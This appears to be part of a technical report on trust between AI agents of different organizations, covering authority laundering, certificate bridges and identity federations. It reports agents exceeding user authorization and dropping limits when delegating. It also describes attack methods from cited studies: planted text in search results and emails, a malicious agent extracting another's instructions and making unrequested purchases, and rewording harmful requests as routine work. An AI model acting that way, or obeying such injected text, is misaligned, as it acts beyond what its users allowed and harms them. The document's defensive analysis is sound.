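*Authority laundering* means obtaining a forbidden effect by sending the request through an agent with broader permissions. The term applies only when a rule forbids the person or agent making the request from causing the effect, the intermediary's own permissions allow it, and nobody entitled to lift the rule has done so.

Someone who can't do a thing themselves may still be allowed to have it done. Dana cannot issue an airline ticket, but no rule prevents her from getting one. In O'Reilly's example of a payer, a bookkeeper and a bank, only the banking agent needs the power to move money. Keeping that power from the other two is good security, and the payer does not evade any restriction by asking for a payment.

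Whether Dana can lift a rule depends on who made it. She set the price ceiling, so she can raise it, and if she approves the 1,450-euro seat, Birch may buy it. But she cannot waive an airline's ban on unauthorized AI assistants, so sending such an assistant's request through a travel agency would still be laundering, even with her approval.

The definition applies whether Alder's agent hides Cedar's refusal deliberately or just leaves it out of a summary. It also applies if Birch's agent knows about the refusal and buys the seat anyway, in which case Birch has knowingly helped to get around Dana's limits.

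### Testing possible rules

Cedar needs a rule that prevents requesters from gaining authority by going through another organization's agent but still lets travel agencies do their job. The table compares four rules on four requests that Birch might send. Cedar should allow the first and last requests and refuse the other two.

| Cedar's rule | Buy Dana a seat within her limits | Buy Dana a seat that breaks her limits | Cancel Dana's flight for another client | Buy seats for Birch to resell |
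|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only Birch's permissions | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Allow only what every party could do at Cedar directly | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Check Birch's permissions and the user's entitlement | Allows | Refuses only if Cedar has her limits | Refuses | Refuses, because there is no user |
| Keep authority held for clients apart from Birch's own | Allows | Refuses only if the client credential includes her limits | Refuses | Allows |

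The second rule allows only the actions that every party has permission to take. In the original example, Alder has no account at Cedar and therefore no permissions there, so the rule allows nothing. Diaconu and colleagues avoid this result by counting what Alder's agent may delegate rather than what it could do directly at Cedar.

The third rule is the two-sided check in Reece's requirement R6. Reece warns against the tempting shortcut of giving the agent all of the user's permissions. That creates an *over-privileged deputy*, so anyone who takes control of the agent can do everything the user can.

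The two-sided check works best for things that already belong to somebody. Cedar can look up whose flight it is, although it also needs evidence of who is asking. But a new ticket belongs to nobody yet, and Dana is as entitled as anyone to buy one, so Cedar can refuse the 1,450-euro purchase only if it also receives her limits.

Under the fourth rule, Cedar gives Birch one credential for its own business and another for each client, valid only for that client's bookings. This resembles Tymshare's command for choosing an authority, and it works only if Birch chooses the right credential. If the language model in Birch's agent makes the choice, a misleading message could cause it to use the agency's own credential. Birch's ordinary software should choose the credential from the caller's authenticated identity, before the model reads the message. If another client then asked to cancel Dana's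 flight, Cedar would receive the request with that client's credential and refuse it.

### Malice, manipulation and honest mistakes

A malicious agent can ask a more powerful agent to take an action that it is not allowed to take itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a search agent that has no access to a door lock. The search agent persuades a trusted agent, which does have access, to unlock the door.

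In other cases, someone manipulates a harmless agent into making the request. The same researchers found that text planted in a search result could make a search agent send the request to the lock. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar attack through an email inbox. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service can authenticate it but cannot tell that the payment goes beyond what the user authorized.

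An agent that receives a job can also manipulate the agent that sent it. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built two demonstrations of this using A2A. In both, a user's financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news, and the research assistant sent extra messages before returning the answer. In one, these messages got the financial assistant to reveal the user's chat history and its own instructions and tools. In the other, they led it to buy 10 shares that the user had not asked for.

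Users of an ordinary chat app would probably have seen only the news summary. Unit 42 attributes the attack to trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A, and had not seen it used outside its own tests. In Dana's case, a malicious agent at Birch could use a conversation about flights to make Alder's agent misuse its access to Alder's systems.

Authority can also grow without an attacker. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. Each agent had its own isolated computer environment, with private files and credentials. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When they delegated part of a job, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements, which led to unauthorized actions.

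A single agent can overstep in the same way. The 19.2 percent rate in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* comes from 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason for longer did not significantly change the rate. The agents overstepped about as often when the action could directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it could not.

O'Reilly calls one result of careless delegation a *ghost permission*. For example, an analyst's assistant with access to a customer database asks a second agent to summarize some transactions. The second agent now works with customer records, although no administrator gave it access to them. Similarly, if Birch's agent sends Dana's whole profile to a hotel's agent to get a room quote, the hotel's agent gets her passport number even though nobody decided it should.

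### How readily agents obey other agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models are especially prone to act as confused deputies because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models available in July 2025 to run a harmful command. Seventeen ran it when the instruction came directly in a prompt, 15 when it was hidden in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Three had resisted at least one of the other two methods.

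The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the command even once in up to 18 attempts, so the test does not show how often a model runs it. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, and the researchers deliberately gave it little security guidance. Both agents also belonged to the same system. Birch's agent could have firmer instructions and trust messages from outside less.

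Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tested what makes models comply with harmful requests. They gave four small models 30 such requests in several forms, with three attempts at each. One form reworded the request as routine work, for example by presenting a transfer to an attacker as payment of a vendor's invoice. In others, a second model turned the reworded request into a plan. The tested model received this plan either as an ordinary message or with a statement that the planner had "validated and approved" the task.

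| Model | Openly harmful request | Reworded as routine work | Plan as an ordinary message | Plan marked as approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 64.4% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6% | 50.0% | 41.1% | 56.7% |

The claim of approval made Gemini and DeepSeek more compliant, barely affected GPT, and made Claude less compliant. Rewording had a more consistent effect. When Liu and colleagues added 84 scenarios from other benchmarks, rewording raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points for three of the models and had no clear effect on Claude. In a separate test, telling the receiving model to evaluate the task for itself sharply reduced compliance.

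The models had no tools, so these rates measure compliant answers rather than completed attacks. Another language model graded the answers and marked 13 to 28 percentage points more of them as compliant than two alternative graders did. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the individual rates.

An intermediary offered protection mainly when it refused the request. When Claude was the planner and GPT-4o-mini received its output, compliance was 6.3 percent if Claude refused and 78.6 percent if it produced a plan. By the same logic, Birch's agent could make a suspicious request more likely to succeed by rewriting it as a neatly written booking request.

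Agents working for different organizations also rarely question one another's claims. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction but did nothing about it. *A2ABreak* (2026) found virtually no earlier systematic analysis of A2A's security.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

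An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use them directly, without persuading the agent to do anything. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore treats token theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy. A large theft of this kind in August 2025 involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift reach customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

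According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data to between August 8 and at least August 18. The attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Because the tokens were real, the attack did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

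Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of them (Cloudflare, 2025). On August 17 the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until August 23. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse.

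The breach shows a weakness in giving an intermediary a separate credential for each client. Drift already had separate tokens for its customers' connections, but one intruder could take them together. Birch would have the same problem if it stored all its client credentials in one place.

Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, so a service that enforced that list could have blocked logins with a token from any other address. Cloudflare recommends restricting addresses this way, tying connections to a particular session, replacing credentials often, and giving outside applications only the access they need.

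### What the defenses cost

The most direct defense is to make sure that Birch's agent has no other authority to fall back on. Reece calls permissions that an agent can use without a specific grant *ambient authority*. They include saved login sessions and a user's own credentials. Birch could run its agent without these permissions, or Cedar could refuse to accept them from agents, if Cedar can tell which requests come from agents. Either way, Birch would lose some useful automation. For example, if a flight were canceled at night, Birch's agent could not rebook the passengers without new grants from them or their employers.

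Another defense is an independent check just before the action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a system where one agent gathered information, a second reviewed the task and a third carried it out. They ran a set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times.

In one attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the reviewing agent with a program that forged approvals. Without protection, every unsafe action went through. When they required a signed token tied to the task and checked each action against a separate policy, none went through, even though the reviewer was still compromised. In another test, where the attacker had the signing key, the policy check alone still stopped every unsafe action, but the token alone stopped none. They conclude that a signature can establish where an approval came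 from, but not whether the action is permitted.

The first policy used the same labels the researchers used to grade the results, so its perfect score was unsurprising. A second policy, written without those labels, did equally well, but the same team wrote both. The test also took place inside one system, whereas Cedar would have to write its own policy for requests from companies it knows much less about.

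A second attack planted a forged approval in a document. The reviewer became so strict that it approved no unsafe tasks but also blocked 49 percent of the legitimate ones. Adding a model that removed forged approvals before the review cut this to 7 percent, but required one more model call per task. The reviewer then approved about 4 percent of the unsafe tasks, which the later policy check stopped. If Cedar relied only on a reviewer this strict, it might turn away almost half of its honest customers.

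Provenance tracking records where an instruction came from and follows it through later steps. Liu and colleagues cite one such system, ARGUS, which builds graphs of what influenced an agent. They also cite ChainCaps, which instead gives a chain of tool calls a set of permissions that can only shrink. Prakash's test showed that signed delegation records take little time to check. Keeping the record intact when a model rewrites a request is harder. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that final records could lose their connection to the instructions that authorized them.

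### What these defenses do not catch

An agent can misuse authority it legitimately has, for instance when a false listing leads it to make a poor choice within Dana's limits. Reece excludes this problem from the scope of the requirements.

A series of permitted steps can also lead to a result nobody would have approved. In another of O'Reilly's examples, an agent that may read a company's revenue figures asks a charting agent for a graph, and the charting agent uses an outside service to draw it. The figures have now left the company, although each agent stayed within its permissions as it understood them. A complete provenance record would show the route the figures took, but preventing the transfer would still require a rule against sending them outside the company.

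False information can lead to a valid approval. If Birch's agent wrongly reports that Cedar has no refundable seats left, Dana may agree to the 1,450-euro ticket. She is entitled to change her own limits, so this is not authority laundering, and Cedar would see a genuine approval for the ticket it sold.

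## Cross-certification, bridge authorities and name constraints

If Cedar signed its list of available fares and Birch's agent forwarded it, Alder could catch a false report that Cedar has no refundable seats left. But Alder has never dealt with Cedar, so it can't tell whether the signing key belongs to the airline or to an impostor. Cedar has the same problem with Alder's key when it receives a grant from Alder. Governments and companies used certificates to solve this problem long before AI agents existed.

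### From Alder's key to Cedar's

A *certification authority* (CA) is an organization that signs a *certificate* to vouch that a public key belongs to a particular name. Suppose Alder and Cedar each run a CA. Cedar's CA has issued a certificate for the key Cedar's agent uses to sign fare lists, but Alder's software accepts only Alder's own CA as a trust anchor.

Alder's CA can close the gap by issuing a certificate for the key of Cedar's CA. A certificate that one CA issues to another to establish trust is a *cross-certificate*. Together, the cross-certificate and the agent's certificate form a *certification path*, a series in which each certificate contains the key for checking the next. Cooper sets out the standard procedure for checking a path, called *path validation*. Alder's software would apply it like this:

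1. It verifies the signature on the cross-certificate with the key of Alder's CA. It also checks the issuer's name and the dates, and confirms that Alder's CA has not revoked the certificate.
2. It checks that the cross-certificate allows its holder to issue certificates. Without this check, anyone with an ordinary certificate could act as a CA.
3. It notes any limits that the cross-certificate sets for the rest of the path.
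4. It takes the public key of Cedar's CA from the cross-certificate and repeats the checks in step 1 on the agent's certificate.
5. It compares the agent's certificate with the limits from step 3.

The software rejects the path if any check fails, or if a certificate contains a critical extension that it cannot process. Otherwise, it can attribute the key to Cedar's agent and use that key to verify the fare list.

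This cross-certificate works in only one direction. For Cedar to check Alder's grants in the same way, Cedar's CA must also issue one to Alder's CA.

### Replacing 380 certificates with 40

If 20 organizations all want to check one another's certificates, each CA has to issue cross-certificates to the other 19, for a total of 20 × 19 = 380. A *bridge CA* reduces this number by standing in the middle. Each member issues one cross-certificate to the bridge and receives one in return, so 20 members need only 40. For *n* organizations,

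$$\text{direct links} = n(n-1), \qquad \text{links through a bridge} = 2n$$

A 21st organization would need 40 new cross-certificates without the bridge and two with it.

The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *FBCA Cross-Certification Evaluation Framework* (2024) states that a bridge CA issues no certificates to ordinary users or software, except those it needs for its own operations. Its members don't need to adopt it as their trust anchor. Alder's software would still start from Alder's own CA and reach Cedar through the bridge.

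But Alder also accepts organizations it has never examined, including any that join later. This transitive trust can extend a long way. An application recorded in Mozilla's Bugzilla describes the US government's bridge as becoming a "world-wide transitive-trust engine", because it had links to foreign governments, companies and other bridges. A member's safety therefore depends heavily on how the bridge chooses and supervises its other members.

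### Joining the US Federal Bridge

The US Federal Bridge Certification Authority links federal agencies with one another and with outside organizations. It belongs to the Federal PKI, the government's *public key infrastructure*, which is the set of CAs, rules and procedures through which it manages certificates. A private company that wants to join has to go through five stages:

1. It finds a federal agency to sponsor it. The agency signs a letter supporting the business case, which must show that the link would benefit the US government. The company also shows that it can bear the financial risks of running a CA.
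2. It submits its rules for issuing certificates, along with samples and a letter from an independent auditor.
3. It compares its rules with the bridge's in a detailed table, which federal staff review.
4. It takes part in tests of whether federal systems can validate its certificates. It may try three times in a year before it risks having to apply again.
5. The Federal PKI Policy Authority votes. If it approves, the two sides sign an agreement and the bridge issues the cross-certificate.

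The comparison in stage 3 matches the company's certificates to the bridge's *assurance levels*. A level reflects how strongly the CA has tied the key to its holder, how the holder controls the private key, and how secure the CA is. The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the Federal Bridge Certification Authority* (2024) defines 12 policies, each with its own identifier. They range from "rudimentary" to "high", and only government CAs may use "high". The "medium hardware" policy differs from "medium" only in its stricter rules for the hardware that holds the private key. Some policies cover "devices", a term that includes software applications, so an AI agent could presumably qualify for a certificate under one of them.

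Members must also pass an independent audit every year. *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*, a government guide for program managers and auditors, calls these audits the primary way to ensure that members follow the rules. Under guidance from Federal PKI (2017), an auditor first checks whether a CA's written procedures satisfy its policy, and then whether its staff and systems follow those procedures. The auditor must have several years of experience with such audits. The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *FPKI Annual Review Requirements* then calls for a vote on whether to continue the relationship.

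Three of the bridge's 11 outside and agency affiliates in 2026 were themselves bridges. The Policy Authority reviews how each of these bridges admits and supervises its members, rather than evaluating every member, and that bridge's auditor confirms that the members' audits are on file. The government's supervision therefore relies on hop-by-hop trust, even though its software can verify every signature in the path.

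An airline and a travel agency that work together for years could justify a process this demanding. It would not help an agent that discovers a new hotel chain during a booking, unless the chain had already joined.

### What a cross-certificate can limit

Suppose the travel industry sets up a bridge of its own. Alder's software receives a fare list from Cedar's agent and finds this path:

| Certificate | Issuer | Holder | Contents |
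|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder's CA | Travel bridge | At most one more CA certificate may follow. No names under `alder.example`. Alder's "standard" policy corresponds to the bridge's "medium". |
| 2 | Travel bridge | Cedar's CA | No more CA certificates may follow. Only names under `cedar.example`. The bridge's "medium" corresponds to Cedar's "verified". |
| 3 | Cedar's CA | Cedar's agent | The name `agent.cedar.example` and the policy "verified". |

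The *path length* limit controls how many more CAs can join the path. Cedar's CA may issue certificates to Cedar's agents, but it may not authorize another CA, such as a baggage contractor's.

*Name constraints* control which names the later certificates may contain. A CA can list permitted names, excluded names or both. If the CA certificates in a path permit the sets $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ and exclude the sets $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, then

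$$\text{allowed names} = (P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \cdots) \setminus (X_1 \cup X_2 \cup \cdots)$$

where a certificate without a permitted list permits every name. Each additional certificate can shrink the allowed set but can't enlarge it, so the rule attenuates the power to vouch for names. Alder excludes its own names so that no outside CA can vouch for someone posing as one of Alder's systems. These limits apply separately to each type of name, so a constraint on domain names does not restrict email addresses.

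*Policy mapping* connects one organization's assurance levels to another's. Alder requires "standard", which corresponds to "medium" at the bridge and "verified" at Cedar. Each mapping depends on someone's judgment that two policies are close enough, and small differences could add up over a long path. Alder can therefore *inhibit* mapping after a certain point. If it sets this limit to 1 in certificate 1, the bridge's mapping in certificate 2 still applies, but mappings in later certificates do not. If it sets the limit to 0, the bridge's mapping has no effect, and Cedar's certificate no longer meets Alder's requirement.

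Under Cooper's rules, software can also accept a path that satisfies none of its policies, unless its own settings or a certificate in the path require a match.

Alder's software accepts the path in the table because only one CA certificate follows the first, `agent.cedar.example` is an allowed name, and the two mappings link "verified" to "standard".

Suppose an intruder breaks into Cedar's CA and issues a certificate for `agent.birch.example`, hoping to sign messages as Birch's agent. The signatures, dates, policies and path length are all valid. But certificate 2 permits only names under `cedar.example`, so Alder's software rejects the path. Without such constraints, an intruder in any member's CA could impersonate all the other members of the bridge. The intruder can still issue false certificates for Cedar's own agents, and these would remain valid until Cedar or the bridge discovered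 the break-in and revoked the right certificates.

### How browsers came to trust the Federal PKI by accident

Web browsers have their own lists of CAs that they accept as trust anchors. The Federal PKI applied to join Mozilla's list for Firefox. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the application seemed unlikely ever to succeed, because it would have been so hard to bring the whole Federal PKI into line with Mozilla's rules. Some of the Federal PKI's CAs had not been audited.

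Browsers accepted Federal PKI certificates anyway. From 2009, Symantec, whose CA was on Mozilla's list, regularly had a valid cross-certificate to the Federal Bridge. IdenTrust, another CA on the list, issued similar ones from January 2011. A browser could follow a chain of certificates from either company's key through the Federal Bridge to the bridge's members. As far as Mozilla's investigator could tell, this made every certificate in the Federal PKI publicly trusted.

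When Symantec joined the Federal PKI, the rules required cross-certificates in both directions. The government needed only the certificate from the bridge to Symantec, which let federal systems accept the certificates of Symantec's customers. The certificate from Symantec to the bridge unintentionally created a trust path from browsers to the government's network of certificate authorities.

Symantec appears not to have understood the effect on browsers until about February 2016, when Eric Mill, a US government technologist, pointed it out. IdenTrust revoked its cross-certificate that month, about a week after Mozilla notified it. Symantec let its own expire in July.

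Symantec blamed the browsers for not processing the policy extensions that the Federal PKI used. This explains how the accident happened, since the policy limits had no effect in browsers that ignored them. But Symantec had put the cross-certificate under a key that browsers trusted, so the certificate needed limits that browsers would enforce. Mozilla also objected that Symantec, which said it had known of issues with the arrangement since 2014, never told Mozilla that it was extending public trust to the entire Federal PKI.

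Mozilla required CAs to disclose their intermediate certificates by June 30, 2016, and a discussion between Bowen and Stradling (2016) shows that many were still missing from its records that month. Symantec later told Mozilla that it was moving its remaining Federal PKI certificates away from keys that browsers trusted, because the certificates didn't need a link to those keys to work. The cross-certificates were one of many problems Mozilla investigated at Symantec. Afterward, browser makers agreed to phase out trust in Symantec's CAs, and Mozilla scheduled the final step in Firefox for October 2018.

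### Software that misapplies name constraints

A name constraint, too, protects Alder only if Alder's software applies it correctly. Engineers at Netflix wanted to create a CA that could vouch only for internal systems, so they built BetterTLS to test whether browsers and other programs would enforce that limit. They first released it in April 2017 and found several kinds of error.

Some programs looked for a website's name in two certificate fields, the older "common name" and a newer one for alternative names, but applied the constraints only to the newer one. The intruder at Cedar's CA could have exploited this by putting `agent.birch.example` in the older field. Other programs accepted a certificate with a forbidden name if it also had a permitted one, although the standard requires every name to pass.

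In December 2021, one version of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, still let a certificate evade limits on internet addresses by listing an address as its common name. Several other programs made the opposite mistake and rejected valid certificates. BetterTLS describes this as reasonable because the extra caution is unlikely to cause trouble in practice.

These results are now several years old, and some software has improved. The developers of the Go programming language added the BetterTLS tests to their own in 2025. According to the note accompanying the change to Go's *crypto/tls*, Go passed all the tests for name constraints and path building. Alder would still have to test all the software its own agents use, since one weak program could accept a certificate that the others reject.

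### The difficulty of finding a path

Before software can validate a certificate path, it has to find a complete one. If each CA has only one issuer, there is only one route to follow. Cross-certificates add alternative routes, dead ends and loops. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Cooper, 2005) gives developers advice on finding paths under these conditions.

The Federal PKI helps software search by putting web addresses in its certificates. *FPKI Ecosystem Changes* explains that one address leads to the certificates of the CA that issued the certificate being checked. Most CA certificates also have a second address, which leads to the certificates the CA has issued to others. Software can therefore search from either end, and the government uses the same addresses to map the whole network.

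If the first chain of certificates contains an expired one, good software tries another chain. When Netflix's engineers wrote their test for this, many programs could follow only one chain. This weakness caused trouble for Let's Encrypt, a CA that many websites use. One of its intermediate CAs had certificates from two trust anchors. Older devices recognized only the older anchor, whose own certificate expired on September 30, 2021, while newer devices relied on the other. Ideally, websites would have sent both certificates and let each device choose, but many programs couldn't handle the choice, which exposed websites and their visitors to outages.

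Replacing a bridge's key creates a similar period with two routes. In August 2026 the US government published *Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration*, a plan to replace the bridge's 2048-bit key with a stronger 4096-bit one. The new bridge was to issue 11 cross-certificates to affiliates by September 4, and the old bridge was to revoke its cross-certificates by November 27. Federal systems that accept outside certificates had to update their lists between those dates or risk rejecting valid users.

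The plan also advises federal systems to distrust *return cross-certificates*, which lead from the bridge back to the government's main CA. A few outside partners need these certificates, but federal systems do not, and blocking them should prevent software from building unintended paths. Administrators still have to block such paths by hand, ten years after the discovery about browsers.

### What a certificate adds to an agent's request

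If Cedar validates a certificate for Alder's agent, it learns that the agent's key belongs to Alder and roughly how carefully a CA checked that. End-to-end verification depends on this link between key and company.

Cedar can't tell from the certificate what Dana wants. Name constraints limit whom a CA may vouch for, not what those parties may buy, cancel or disclose. Assurance levels describe how identity was checked and how keys are protected, so an agent with a "high" certificate could still misread Dana's price limit. Path length counts only CAs, so even a limit of zero on Birch's CA would not stop Birch's agent from passing Dana's job to another company.

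Current proposals for agents therefore use certificates mainly for identity. King and colleagues list X.509 certificates as one suitable credential format, alongside JSON Web Tokens and verifiable credentials. Their March 2026 draft requires each trust domain to define its own trust anchors and decide which credential types and assurance levels it accepts. It recommends that credentials last only hours or days, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless, and that an agent keep the same identifier when its keys change. Some agent name services also use certificates to connect an agent's name to its key. OpenID Federation builds similar chains of trust from signed statements about login systems.

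King and colleagues allow either a claim in a token or a chain of credentials to link an agent to the person or organization it acts for. The chain starts with that person or organization.

For Dana's trip, Cedar could validate Alder's certificate through the travel bridge and then use Alder's key to verify a separate grant that contains the 1,200-euro limit. If Dana canceled, Alder could revoke the grant and keep the certificate, which its agent would still need for other employees' trips.

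## Identity federations in research and business

A certificate ties a key to Alder but contains nothing about Alder's staff. An *identity federation*, which also covers people, is a group of organizations that accept one another's statements about their users under common rules. Universities have run large federations for more than a decade.

### Logging in abroad through eduGAIN

eduGAIN connects the national federations of universities and research institutes. GÉANT, the association of European research networks, operates it. GÉANT's *eduGAIN*, an article for the service's 15th year, counts 84 member federations in 2026. At the end of 2025 there were 83, with 6,202 identity providers and 3,906 services, according to Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues (2026), in *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*.

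Suppose a researcher at a university in Helsinki needs to use a data archive that an institute in Milan runs. The two have never dealt with each other.

1. Before anyone logs in, the university registers its identity provider with Haka, the Finnish federation, and the institute registers its archive with IDEM, the Italian one. Each registration includes web addresses and public keys.
2. Each federation publishes this information about its members, the *metadata*, in a signed file. eduGAIN collects the files, checks them and combines them into one signed file, which the national federations pass on to their members.
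3. The researcher opens the archive's website and picks her university from a list. The archive sends her browser to the university's login page.
4. She logs in there, so the archive never sees her password.
5. The university sends the archive a signed statement that she has logged in. The statement can include *attributes*, such as her name, her email address or the fact that she is on the staff.
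6. The archive looks up the university's key in the metadata, verifies the signature and decides whether to admit her.

The statements and the metadata use SAML, an older standard for exchanging login information. eduGAIN takes no part in steps 3 to 6, so the login doesn't depend on a live call to a central service. However, the metadata has to be fresh. In October 2025, for example, eduGAIN listed the file from North Macedonia's 52-member federation as valid for eight days.

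As with a bridge authority, trust here is transitive. The archive accepts a university it has never examined because Haka has registered it.

### What the home institution reveals

A valid signature does not guarantee that the archive gets the information it needs. The university decides which attributes to send to each service, a decision known as *attribute release*. If the archive needs an email address and the university withholds it, the researcher may log in at the university and still be unable to access the archive.

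Federations use *entity categories* to label services with similar needs. The best-known label is Research and Scholarship, from REFEDS, a group that sets common rules for academic federations. According to REFEDS, an identity provider that supports the label must be willing to send a fixed set of attributes (a lasting identifier, an email address and a name) to every service that has it. An administrator therefore doesn't have to approve each service.

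The label also works across borders. Under its *Attribute Release Policy v20240322* (2024), South Africa's federation, SAFIRE, automatically applies its release rules for this category to services that another federation has labeled. A South African university may therefore rely on a foreign federation's label when it sends a researcher's name to a foreign service.

Kremers and colleagues report how many members had declared support for three common labels by the end of 2025:

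| Label | Purpose | Identity providers | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and Scholarship | Release a basic set of attributes | 2,125 (34%) | 463 (12%) |
| Code of Conduct | Protect the personal data that services receive | 882 (14%) | 312 (8%) |
| Sirtfi | Cooperate on security incidents | 1,418 (23%) | 2,026 (52%) |

Kremers and colleagues call attribute release one of the biggest barriers for services. However, their counts measure declared support, not how often logins fail. A university may declare support but have a badly configured server, or may release plenty of attributes without declaring support.

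Two cases show how the failures happen. In *Lancaster University not releasing attributes*, a post on the forum of the language research network CLARIN, the university's support staff say they release no attributes to unknown services but will add a service on request. In *eduGAIN*, a discussion among users of the event-planning software Indico, a site had used email addresses to identify people. Some home institutions appeared to send only a persistent identifier and the person's affiliation, so their users could not log in. The participants traced part of the problem to institutions that decide what to release based on the Research and Scholarship label.

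Caution about privacy law is one reason administrators withhold user attributes. GÉANT notes that administrators in some countries feel legally safer if they release nothing by default. In the United States, a working group of InCommon, the national academic federation, found that restrictive policies had become the norm. Internet2 (2018) traces this to conservative readings of privacy rules and to a belief among central IT staff that contracts for business software determine which attributes a university needs to release. That belief does not account for researchers who use a colleague's server in another country without a contract.

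### Assurance and security incidents

The archive also relies on the university's check of the researcher's identity. An *assurance level* describes how carefully an institution verified a person's identity and, in some schemes, how securely the person logged in. An archive of public data might accept anyone with a working university account, but a supercomputing center may need a higher assurance level. Kremers and colleagues report that the login service for EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing program, checks passports and requires more than one proof of identity at login. eduGAIN plans to require a baseline level of assurance from every member but had not implemented the rule by the end of 2025.

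If a thief uses the researcher's password, the archive may notice strange downloads, but only the university can lock the account. Organizations that adopt *Sirtfi*, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity, declare that others can reach them about such incidents and that they will cooperate.

eduGAIN also has a central response team, which handled 41 security tickets in 2025. The team tests whether each national federation's security contact answers, and 81 of 83 met the requirement. Among individual identity providers and services, only 44.6 percent listed a security contact. For the rest, the archive would have to go through the national federation while the thief was still logged in.

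### How members join and leave

Members vote on admitting new federations. According to GÉANT, each federation has an equal vote, and voting takes up to two weeks. The whole process can take much longer. Burkina Faso's federation first signed in October 2023, according to eduGAIN's *Membership news from last 18 months*, and became a member 19 months later, in May 2025, according to a later copy of the log. Tanzania's federation joined one day after signing, but that day probably covers only the last step, because eduGAIN now processes applications before inviting candidates to sign.

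Removal also happens at the federation level. In January 2023, eduGAIN removed two Russian federations at the request of its executive committee. Any university that relied on either federation to connect to eduGAIN lost its connection, whatever its own conduct.

### Links between pairs of companies

Companies usually connect their login systems two at a time. For example, Alder and Birch exchange keys and addresses, agree on which attributes Alder will send, and test the connection. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *bilateral* federation. In a *multilateral* federation, a third party mediates trust because a separate agreement for every pair would be impractical.

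A multilateral federation, like a bridge CA, reduces the number of links needed. Each of eduGAIN's roughly 10,000 identity providers and services registers once. Connecting them separately could require more than 24 million links.

A bilateral link lets Alder and Birch settle exactly what Birch needs to know about Dana, write a contract that fits their business instead of accepting a federation's standard terms, and end the arrangement without affecting others. An employer with five travel suppliers has little reason to want anything else. The number of links becomes a problem if Alder's agent is supposed to pick new hotels and airlines during a job.

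### Building a trust chain

OpenID Federation is a newer standard for multilateral federations. According to *The Journey to OpenID Federation 1.0 is Complete* (2026), work on it began in 2016, when Lucy Lynch challenged Roland Hedberg to bring eduGAIN's approach to OpenID Connect. The design later grew to cover any protocol. Members publish short signed *entity statements*, and recipients fetch the ones they need instead of receiving one large file.

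Suppose the travel industry runs such a federation and Alder has joined. Alder's agent contacts Cedar directly for the first time. Cedar has to assemble a *trust chain* of four statements:

| Statement | Issuer | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder's agent | Itself | Its keys, its role, the scopes it wants, and Alder's address |
| 2 | Alder | Alder's agent | The agent's keys and Alder's policy |
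| 3 | Travel federation | Alder | Alder's keys, the federation's policy and any constraints |
| 4 | Travel federation | Itself | The federation's keys |

Cedar starts at the bottom and works up:

1. It fetches statement 1 from a standard location at the agent's web address. The statement names Alder as the agent's immediate superior.
2. It fetches the statement that Alder publishes about itself. This names the travel federation as Alder's superior and gives the address where Alder issues statements about its agents.
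3. It gets statement 2 from Alder, and statements 3 and 4 from the federation.
4. It verifies each signature with the keys in the next statement up. It checks statement 4 with the federation's key, which Cedar's administrators installed beforehand as a trust anchor.
5. It checks the dates, the constraints and the policies.

Hedberg and colleagues avoid relying on website certificates for the signing keys, because systems differ in which certification authorities they trust and attackers have compromised certificates before. Cedar still needs a safe way to get the federation's own key, and the standard lets the federation choose the method.

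A chain expires as soon as any statement in it does:

$$t_{\text{chain}} = \min(t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4)$$

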